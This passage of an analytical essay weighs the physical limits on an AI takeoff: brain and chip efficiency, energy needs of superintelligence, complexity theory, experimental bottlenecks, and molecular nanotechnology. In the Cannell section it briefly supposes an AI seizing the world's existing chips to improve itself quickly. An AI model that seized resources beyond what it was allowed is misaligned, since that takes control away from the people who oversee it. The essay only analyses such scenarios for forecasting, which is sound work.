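The software figure is the least well supported, although it makes up more than half of the total on Earth. The five factors of ten hold only if GPT-6 turns out about as capable as one educated person after all that training. If it is far more capable, less of its computation was wasted than this figure implies. The rest of the software figure is a judgement about how much better than a brain a learning machine could be, and the ends of Davidson's range differ by a factor of 100 million. The estimate for conventional chips is much better supported because it rests on measured properties of transistors and wires.

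The higher chip figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because it leaves out the extra energy that Ho and colleagues allow for reliability. If the machine loses that energy as heat, the gain falls from 6.5 orders of magnitude to between 4.5 and 5.5. The production figure is an upper limit, not a forecast. Generating 3,000 times today's electricity with ordinary solar panels would require covering more than half of the Earth's surface, including the oceans.

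The figures suggest that AI is far from any physical ceiling. A hundredfold improvement from better conventional chips would already be a large change. But even if all the figures were right, they wouldn't show how much more capable each factor of ten makes an AI, or how long it takes to gain one.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on machine learning and graphics chips, thinks there is much less room for improvement. He sets out the physics in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on LessWrong. If the brain were a million times less efficient than practical limits allow, AI hardware could improve another millionfold after matching it, and an intelligence explosion might compress those gains into a short time. If the brain is already close to the limits, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvements by the time they match it, and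 takeoff would be slower.

Cannell argues that the brain is close to the limit of energy efficiency for a computer of its size. Reliably switching one bit takes about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), some 55 times Landauer's limit. He counts a similar amount of energy for every nanometre of wire that a signal travels along. Given the length of the brain's wiring and how often its neurons fire, he estimates that sending signals takes at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, the connections between neurons, because each has to combine signals with reasonable precision, which takes large numbers of charged particles. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within a factor of ten or so of the limit.

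Cannell suggests that the brain is slow because it evolved to use its energy for a large memory instead of speed. Its neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a computer's clock. By his figures, a brain that ran a million times faster would use a million times the power. That is 10 megawatts, enough to make the skull's surface much hotter than the Sun's.

Cannell argues mainly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long held that an AI might go from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability within days or hours. Yudkowsky put the brain at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, so each takes about 10⁻¹³ joules. Dividing this by a million leaves less than one electronvolt, which is too little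 energy for one reliable switch, let alone all the switching a synapse needs.

A sudden jump would therefore have to come from somewhere else. New chips take months or years to arrive. An AI might seize existing ones, but Cannell estimated that the world had under a million high-end AI chips when he wrote, enough for about 10²⁶ operations a day. He assumed that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations and that each further level takes ten times as many as the one before. At the high end, all the chips in the world could not quite train the next level within a week. At the low end, they might train about three further levels in that time.

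The stock of chips has grown greatly since then, so the same calculation now gives shorter times. Cannell expected this, but he also expected the rest of civilisation to become more capable in the meantime, making it harder for one AI to overtake everyone. He also considers a sudden, enormous gain in software efficiency unlikely, because evolution and human researchers both arrived at neural networks. This is some evidence for his view, but it doesn't show that either found the best version of that method. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software efficiency could improve by thirteen factors of ten.

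*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a LessWrong post by DaemonicSigil, disputes the physics. It argues that a machine can recover most of the energy that keeps a bit reliable instead of losing it as heat. It also argues that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Multiplication also need not work the way synapses do it. Cannell's figures imply about 6,000 electronvolts for one 8-bit multiplication, while erasing the bits involved would take less than a third of one electronvolt.

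Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, which do lose this energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. This concession limits his argument considerably, because superconducting wires or reversible circuits might get past his limit, and a superintelligence might make them practical. But they wouldn't help an AI trying to improve itself quickly on existing chips, which is the case he was mainly arguing about.

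Physicists also disagree about how efficient the brain is. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Jess Riedel says it is very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological signals that use billions of molecules to convey about five bits. Wolpert argues that because the brain uses so much energy, evolution has presumably made it highly efficient. These views are compatible if biology has done well with its own materials but other materials allow much greater efficiency.

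A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubts that AI hardware has to become as efficient as the brain before AI can improve itself, and expects algorithms as capable as the brain's to come first. If those algorithms run on inefficient chips, most of the hardware improvements will remain to be made when takeoff begins.

A machine also doesn't have to fit in a skull or run on 10 watts. A human-level AI that drew 20 kilowatts, roughly 2,000 times as much as a brain, would use about $17,500 of electricity a year at an industrial price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many engineers earn more than that in three months. A one-gigawatt power station could run 50,000 of these AIs. A comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* puts the world's power supply at under 5 terawatts and calculates that it could run 250 million. That many tireless experts would be many times the number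 of researchers alive today, though the commenter meant the figure as a limit.

Cannell answers that chips and power stations take time to build. This is a good argument against a takeoff within days, but a much weaker one against a takeoff over several years, especially since companies are already building both as fast as they can.

### Would superintelligence need more power than a country has?

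One paper claims that power rules out superintelligence altogether, at least on present kinds of chip. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, propose this formula:

power needed = power of one brain × f × G × s

A human brain uses 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, set at either one or all eight billion. The factor s is how many times greater the machine's intelligence has to be than theirs, set at 3 because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

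Almost everything depends on f, which they set at 2.7 × 10¹³. They took it from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates brain tissue in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million mouse neurons took 270 kilowatts, so a human brain, with 10,000 times as many neurons, would take 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real tissue, and they multiplied by that too. (Their figures actually give an f about four times smaller, but this makes little difference to the result.)

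Stiefel and Coggan conclude that a superintelligence would need between 970 terawatts and 7.8 trillion terawatts, while the United States can generate about 1.2 terawatts. But by the same formula, matching one person would take about 90 times the electricity the world generates. AI systems released since 2023 already outperform most people at many tasks in mathematics and programming, using a tiny fraction of that power. Stiefel and Coggan would not count this as equivalent intelligence, because they set aside success in limited domains. Even so, it is strong evidence that a machine can do demanding mental work without imitating brain tissue.

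They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation. We can check this amount using Landauer's limit, which implies that a 12-watt brain at body temperature can erase at most 4 × 10²¹ bits a second. Scaled up to a human brain running in real time, the Blue Brain simulation would perform about 4 × 10²³ operations a second, each of which erases several bits. So unless the brain computes reversibly, it can't be doing that much computation. Most of the simulation's work is describing the molecules, not doing whatever the molecules compute. The physicist Jared Kaplan argued to Open Philanthropy that limits of this kind are evidence against the view that matching the brain requires very detailed biophysical simulation.

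A more realistic f can come from Cannell's estimate that the brain's work is equivalent to perhaps 10¹⁶ ordinary chip operations a second. Ten H100s can do that on 7 kilowatts, which makes f about 600. The table applies both values to three sizes of group:

| People the machine must surpass threefold | Stiefel and Coggan's f | f from ten H100s per brain |
|---|---|---|
| One | 970 TW | 21 kW |
| One million | 970 million TW | 21 GW |
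| Eight billion | 7.8 trillion TW | 170 TW |

The last column gives rough estimates that leave out cooling. A brain-sized network would also need many more chips just to hold it in memory, although those chips could then run several copies at once. A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* adds that the number of operations needed to imitate a brain is not the same as the amount of computation the brain performs. But even if the estimates were a hundred times too low, a machine that surpassed one person threefold would need only about 2 megawatts.

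If surpassing all of humanity required as much computation as eight billion brains, it would still take about 170 terawatts, far more power than the world generates. But a superintelligence only has to beat the best experts at their own tasks, which is much easier. And if chips became 207 times as energy-efficient, which Ho and colleagues consider possible, the 170 terawatts would fall to about 0.8, less than the United States can generate now.

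### Do hard problems make intelligence useless?

A different objection comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the work grows so fast that a computer a thousand times faster can handle only slightly larger cases. The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam suspects that designing intelligence is one of these problems. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so the feedback loop would die out.

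In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies that the example can't be literally right, because the AI could always copy itself and get a successor that was 100% as intelligent. More generally, complexity results often concern exact answers in the worst case, while practical work rarely requires an exact answer or a solution to the worst case. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, yet programmers have found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

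Two machines that face the same steep growth in difficulty can differ enormously in speed, memory and hardware. A small advantage can also bring a large reward. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating with that of a leading program from 2016. The program should score about 94% against him in single games and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. In business or war, an agent that is slightly better at each of many decisions may end up far ahead. An AI can also run as many copies of itself as the hardware allows, even if no copy is better than a person at any hard problem.

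Branwen's reply refutes the claim that complexity would keep AI from mattering much, but it is a weaker answer to Naam's doubts about speed. Branwen accepts that each doubling of intelligence may take much more computation than the last, and answers that the AI can acquire more computers. It probably can, but unless its software improves fast enough to offset the growing need for computation, someone has to manufacture and power those computers before each doubling.

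## Can better thinking replace experiments?

More computers would let a superintelligence think more, but somebody would still have to test its ideas. For a physical technology, this usually means building something and watching what happens. So how soon a takeoff could change the physical world depends partly on how many of these tests a superintelligence could skip.

### Why people run experiments

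Some experiments supply facts that nobody has. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but the theory did not predict its mass, and they could confirm that the particle existed only in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider. A superintelligence could choose its measurements better and learn more from each one, but it would still need new observations to answer a question that no existing observation bears on.

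Engineers also run tests to catch mistakes in a design, even when they know the relevant physics. Simulation already replaces many of these tests. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. The 787 still spent twenty months in flight tests before regulators certified it. Better simulation could probably remove most of the remaining wind-tunnel work and shorten the flight tests.

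Slow processes are harder to avoid. To learn whether a plastic part lasts ten years, an engineer may heat it so that it ages faster. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise, so ten years of ageing at 20 °C would take about seven and a half months at 60 °C. This shortcut works only if heat speeds up the same process that would destroy the part in ordinary use. A better thinker could find more of these shortcuts, but would have to check at least some of them against the slow process.

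A single project can involve several kinds of waiting. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. In the main trial, 30,000 volunteers received two injections four weeks apart, and the researchers then waited for enough of them to catch the disease. The first analysis used 95 cases. With twice as many volunteers, those cases would have appeared in about half the time, but the four weeks between injections would have stayed the same.

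Suppose a project takes twenty rounds, each with one month of thinking and two months of testing, or five years in all. Instant thinking would cut this to forty months, making the project only 1.5 times faster. If better inference also cut the number of rounds to four, the project would take eight months. The dispute is therefore mainly about how many rounds a superintelligence would need and how long each would last.

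### The case that thought is not enough

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears in 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

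Kelly repeats the argument in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* and adds two limits on simulation. A simulation can run faster than the real process only by leaving something out, and researchers have to check it against the real process, which runs at its normal speed. Both points are true, but the first matters only if the missing part affects the answer. Astronomers can simulate a million years of planetary motion quickly because they can ignore nearly everything about a planet except its mass, position and velocity.

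He accepts that AI would speed up science significantly, so he is mainly arguing against instant progress. He says much less about how fast progress could be. He writes that experiments on living things take "years, or months, or at least days", and a takeoff in which each round of experiments takes days would look very different from one in which it takes years.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argues more broadly in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that a mind's abilities depend on its body, tools and surroundings as well as its brain. In his view, improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole production line to keep up. Chollet also claims that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, even though science kept improving its own tools.

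Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He broadly agrees that recent science has not accelerated, but blames human bureaucracies. Neither of them measures progress in physics, and the lack of acceleration could have other causes, such as physicists making the easiest discoveries first.

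Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience to learn a particular task, but his best point is that this doesn't mean it needs a lot. An AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days instead of thirty years. Chollet, like Kelly, shows that there is a limit, but not that it is tight.

The main example in Yudkowsky's reply is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This is weak evidence that thinking can replace experiments, because the program relied on an enormous number of experiments. It played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, which would take a person more than 500 years at an hour a game. It could play so many because the rules of go are completely known, so a computer can simulate the game exactly and with little effort.

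Yudkowsky also argues that smart agents often find ways round bottlenecks, and that this is why the world economy is still growing and did not run out of wheat in 1200. But that growth took centuries, and it doesn't show how much faster a superintelligence could get round such limits.

### How much can a mind learn from little data?

Yudkowsky had earlier made a bolder claim in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit a second. Over about seven weeks they send some four million bits, which form a picture of another universe. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. By then, people have worked out much of that universe's physics.

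Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. In theory, each new bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. At that rate, 33 bits are enough to pick out one person from eight billion, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. But Yudkowsky notes that a bit rules out nothing if it repeats earlier information or is irrelevant to the question.

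The computational physicist who writes as titotal bases a reply on this exception. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. In ten seconds, gravity would move each apple towards the other by about a nanometre. Titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but no webcam could detect either distance. The video would seem to be evidence against the idea that masses attract each other, because the apples fall side by side without visibly moving together.

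Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in the 1790s using lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. General relativity is even harder to detect, and an apple video contains no trace of it. One of the theory's classic tests is a drift in Mercury's orbit that differs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century.

titotal's calculation shows that the webcam could not establish general relativity. It does less damage to the claim that a superintelligence would think of the theory, which is closer to what Yudkowsky wrote. Einstein himself published it in 1915, four years before astronomers first measured how the Sun bends starlight. But an engineer needs to know which theory is true, and a long list of possible theories mostly helps by showing what to measure next.

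A real superintelligence would also start with far more than three frames, as titotal acknowledges, because it would have all of published science. Even in *That Alien Message*, the humans eventually read the aliens' physics papers and send orders to the aliens' laboratories. They finish within three alien days, which is half a billion years for them, so they think some 60 billion times faster than the aliens. The story therefore supports the idea that a fast mind could learn a great deal from other people's experiments, but it doesn't show that such a mind could do without experiments.

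### Predicting the shapes of proteins

In biology, inference has replaced a huge number of measurements of protein shapes. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

In 2020, DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a competition to predict protein shapes that experimenters had measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is considered comparable to an experimental result. DeepMind has since used AlphaFold to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that doing this by experiment would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years.

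But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that researchers had measured and collected in a public archive since 1971. At a common rough estimate of $100,000 each, those measurements cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold needed them before it could produce more than a thousand predictions for each one.

AlphaFold also shows how sceptics can underestimate the alternatives to experiments. Two years before its success, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* dismissed the idea that simulation could replace most testing, because most of the simulations would need an impossible amount of computation. That was a fair objection to simulating every atom in a folding protein, but AlphaFold learned to predict the finished shape directly from the amino-acid chain. Kelly said a fast model must leave something out, and AlphaFold leaves out the folding, but a researcher who only wants the final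 shape doesn't need it.

Some predictions still need checking. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with about a hundred sets of high-quality laboratory data. They found that even the most confident predictions had about twice the error of a good experiment, and that roughly one in ten of those predictions was substantially wrong. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. A doctor also can't tell from a protein's shape whether a drug that attaches to it will help a patient.

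Conditions for AlphaFold were unusually good. The question was precise, the archive of about 170,000 known protein structures was large and consistent, and a program could score its own answers against known ones in a fraction of a second. A superintelligence would find some similar opportunities in other fields, but fusion reactor design, for example, has no comparable archive.

### Robot laboratories and new materials

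Materials science shows what can happen when predictions far outnumber tests. In November 2023, DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures and predicted that about 380,000 of them would be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

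At the same time, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported on the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Software chooses the recipes and revises them after failures. The team said that in seventeen days of continuous work the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, or more than two a day.

A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop then examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. The predictions assumed that each element in a crystal occupies its own set of positions, but in many real crystals different elements are mixed at random over the same positions. The critics thought that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds of this mixed kind, which the software had misidentified. The Berkeley team accepted that an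 expert could analyse the data better, but maintained that the A-Lab had shown robots could make compounds without human help.

Nobody disputed that the robots worked fast, mixing and heating powders around the clock. The mistakes came in interpreting the results. Better thinking could correct such mistakes without another experiment, since the critics did so from the same data. A superintelligence would therefore probably get much more out of such a laboratory than the 2023 software did. It would still have to wait for the furnaces, and then find out whether a compound made as a pinch of powder can be produced by the tonne and survive in use.

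### How long recent tests took

Several results from 2025 and 2026 let us compare the time needed to come up with an idea with the time needed to test it. Researchers at McMaster University and MIT had found a molecule, enterololin, that kills certain gut bacteria, but didn't know how. An AI program predicted in about 100 seconds which group of proteins the molecule attaches to. To test the prediction, the researchers grew bacteria resistant to the drug and found mutations in the genes for those proteins. The laboratory work, including other checks, took about six months, and a faster prediction would have saved less than two minutes. Jonathan Stokes, who led the project, said such studies usually take up to two years, so a good first guess made the experiments at most about four times faster.

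A drug for human patients takes much longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein for a fatal lung disease and to design a molecule, later called rentosertib, that would block the protein. This took about eighteen months, including laboratory tests on fewer than eighty molecules. In June 2025, roughly six years after the project began, researchers published the results of a twelve-week trial in 71 patients. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was too small to prove that the drug works, so larger and longer trials are still needed.

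Sometimes an AI can suggest an answer from results that are already available. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent about a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Before publishing the answer, they asked a Google system called AI co-scientist the same question. Within two days, it ranked their explanation first. This is less surprising given that the system had access to an earlier paper by the team that contained an important part of the answer. The team knew the explanation was right only because they had already done the experiments.

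AI can also save time without needing fewer experiments, by running thousands of them side by side. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. By the companies' own account, OpenAI's model GPT-5 chose the mixtures of ingredients, and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 of them in six rounds, while people prepared and loaded the chemicals. Testing the mixtures one at a time, for an hour each, would have taken over four years.

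### Amodei's middle position

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biophysicist, considers where more intelligence would help and where it would not. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Borrowing an idea from economics, he argues that a project may gain little from more intelligence when it lacks something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

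He lists five things that it may lack or run up against:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and machines move at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
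- **Human rules and habits.** Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people may refuse to change how they live.
- **Physical law.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these limits to be tightest at the start. Over time, intelligence can find ways around some of them, for instance by developing a test on cells that replaces one on animals, or by helping to build a larger particle accelerator, but it can't change the laws of physics. His account seems better than Kelly's or Yudkowsky's, although he doesn't say how long each workaround would take.

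He thinks AI could speed up biology about tenfold, bringing 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of all progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new method for measuring or altering living things. He believes these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were more talented researchers, because the same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets, and many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists first saw the bacterial DNA behind the gene-editing method CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

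The CRISPR example is less clear than Amodei suggests. During those years, researchers had to discover what the DNA was for, and they needed an experiment in 2007 to confirm that it protects bacteria against viruses. A smarter biologist might have thought of that experiment much sooner, but would still have had to run it. Amodei's tenfold figure is an informed guess by someone who has worked in the field.

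He also says that he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both mean going at least a hundred times faster than normal. The shorter period is harder because some experiments have to follow one another. If the longest unavoidable chain of experiments takes three years, nobody can finish it in one year, however many laboratories work at the same time. Ten years is more than enough to finish that chain, and thousands of others can run in parallel.

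Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large groups of patients to detect any benefit. A drug with a large effect can be tested on fewer patients and approved sooner. He thinks the process could take about a year from start to finish for such a drug. Treatments for ageing would be harder to test because ageing takes decades, but he hopes researchers will find reliable early signs of whether a treatment works, so they don't have to wait for the final outcome.

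### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument from biology to technology as a whole. They use a simple model in which research effort produces new ideas with diminishing returns, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones and because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. In this model, a century of progress at recent rates would fit into ten years if total research effort grew at least 600-fold over the decade, which means nearly doubling every year.

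The model includes only thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the requirement up to 1,000-fold, then multiply by ten to get 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the human total, which is a thousand times the requirement. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

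They give several reasons to think experiments would not prevent it. AIs could reuse old data, and simulations could replace some tests. If experiments became the main limit, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the best ones. People could move into laboratory work directed by AIs, and robots could later replace them. The examples from proteins and robot laboratories partly support each of these reasons.

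They also point out that the average speed of progress isn't limited by the slowest field. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects could advance enough to add up to a century's worth. That may be true, but a decade could then bring a century of progress on average and much less in the fields that depend on furnaces and test stands, which makes the conclusion less relevant to spacecraft or power stations.

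The weakest step is the assumption that ten times as much thought can make up for the delays that experiments cause. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers no measurement to support that number. Ten times may be more than enough where thought can replace trials, as it did with proteins, but no amount of thought can make up for the delays if a project needs a fixed series of slow trials. In the earlier example of twenty rounds with two months of testing each, the project would still take forty months even if research effort grew ten-million-fold, unless the extra thought reduced the number of rounds or somebody built faster equipment.

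## Would molecular nanotechnology get round the limits?

A long series of slow trials would matter less if it had to produce only one machine, which then built all the others in days. This is why forecasts of a very fast physical takeoff often rely on molecular nanotechnology. The proposed machines would work quickly because they are small, and if they could copy themselves, they would need almost no factories at the start.

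Suppose a self-copying machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium. After 90 doublings, its descendants weigh about a billion tonnes, more than half as much as the steel the world makes in a year. That takes less than four days if each doubling takes an hour, or 90 years if each takes a year. So the tiny starting weight hardly matters compared with how long a doubling takes and whether anyone can build the first machine.

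### Why small machines would be fast

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out the idea in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. He summarised it for chemists in letters printed in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He writes that moving parts a million times smaller can work a million times as often. A robot arm one metre long, whose hand moves at one metre a second, takes about a second per stroke. At the same hand speed, an arm a thousandth of a millimetre long takes a millionth of a second. Each stroke still moves the same fraction of the arm's weight, so a kilogram of tiny arms can handle a million times as much material as a kilogram of large ones.

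Small machines also have more surface for their weight, which lets them take in materials faster, as Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They can also collect more sunlight for their weight. Making a layer of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre thick from the carbon dioxide in air takes at least 115 kilojoules per square metre. At 10% efficiency, full sunlight supplies that in about 20 minutes. A layer one millimetre thick would need about two weeks of unbroken full sunlight. Physics therefore allows very thin solar-powered machines to double in number within an hour, but only while each new machine has its own patch of sunlight.

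Drexler's 2003 design is a factory that fits on a desk, not a swarm of free-living machines. Conveyors carry small molecules to tiny arms, which press them together so that they react at a chosen spot, a process called mechanosynthesis. Larger arms then join the pieces into bigger ones, and the products can include another factory. Drexler expects about a million reactions a second at each site. At that rate, an arm made of five million atoms that added one atom per reaction would handle its own weight in five seconds. The whole factory would take longer to copy itself, because it also has to copy its conveyors, computers and cooling.

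### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2001 he objected that a chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and a machine that controlled each of them would need more fingers than could fit into the space, since the fingers are made of atoms too. He also objected that an atom that sticks to a finger firmly enough to be carried may not come off in the right place. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that both objections apply to mechanosynthesis and not to self-copying, which cells do without mechanosynthesis.

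Drexler answered in 2003 that his machines have no such fingers. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, which hold them in place, so the arm only has to bring the molecules together in the right position. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, also works without a finger for every atom.

Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but argued that it would have to work in water. He pointed out that living things cannot make steel, copper, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that his factory would contain no water or enzymes. Its arms would line up the molecules that should react and keep all others away. If two molecules gave the wrong product, the engineer would change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley wrote back that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than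 "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley's claim about water was weak. No law of chemistry supports it, and chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in solvents containing almost no water. Drexler, who was not a neutral judge, wrote in a 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim.

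Smalley's remark about the short list of reactions was much better. A factory that copies itself doesn't need every possible reaction, but it needs enough to make all its parts, including the tools that carry out the reactions. Neither Drexler nor Smalley could show whether enough existed. Only experiments could settle the question, and hardly any had been done by 2003.

### What living cells prove

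Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares start from biology instead. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that algae are already solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Many kinds double in ten to twenty hours. Every cell also contains ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to build almost any protein. A motor protein called kinesin walks along fibres inside cells at up to 200 steps a second, pulling cargo.

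Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a designer could do far better than evolution, which can only keep changes that are useful straight away. A nerve in the giraffe's neck runs some fifteen feet from the brain down to the heart and back up to the throat, because it took that route in fish and no single small mutation could reroute it. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by 3% takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are also at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares think life uses such weak material mainly because small changes to it often produce something new that still works, which makes it easy to evolve.

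Cells show that molecular machines are possible, including ones that copy themselves. The giraffe's nerve is weak evidence about how much better such machines could be. Bacteria have vast populations and generations of hours or less, so evolution has had far more chances to improve their molecules than to reroute the nerve. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe the rotating machines inside cells as extremely energy-efficient. Their argument is more convincing about materials, because evolution has hardly tested machines made of diamond. They accept that stronger materials bring trade-offs (diamond, for example, is brittle), but think evolution is nowhere near the best achievable trade-offs.

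Living cells also provide little evidence for the speeds Drexler expects. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, every second, and takes about 20 minutes to make its own weight in protein. Drexler's arms would work 50,000 times faster. He expects this because a ribosome has to wait for the right building block to drift in among many wrong ones, while a conveyor would deliver it directly. But no organism delivers building blocks this way, so the evidence for the higher speed comes entirely from calculation.

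Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence could begin with ribosomes, use them to make proteins that handle other materials, and work its way up to stronger machines. They believe the work is mostly thinking and that the testing need not take long.

### Ten months with diamond

titotal, the physicist who calculated the pull between two apples, looked at what happened when people tried to build such machines. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), he follows the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. (The title refers to Yudkowsky's phrase for tiny self-copying machines made of diamond-like material.) The group planned to place atoms on diamond, then to build complex structures, then to run many tools at once, and finally to build a factory that could copy itself. It expected to finish the first three steps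 by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

Nearly all of its work consisted of computer simulations. One tested a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to hold the pair firmly on the way down and then release it. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing a brick to your hand, gluing it to the wall and ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the pair usually came away with the tool. One version of the tool failed four times out of five, and another failed every time. Two tools that touched could also fuse, which would be a serious problem in a factory full of them.

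A later and more detailed simulation found that the better tool worked every time. titotal doubts this result, but says he doesn't know enough about the method to judge it. Reactions are hard to simulate reliably. Quantum mechanics describes them very accurately, but the computing needed to solve its equations exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations. With the most common one, ten times as many atoms take about a thousand times as much computing, and with more accurate methods the computing grows much faster. A superintelligence could invent better approximations, as AlphaFold's designers did for protein shapes. But AlphaFold learned from a large archive of measured structures, and no comparable archive exists for reactions between tiny tools and surfaces.

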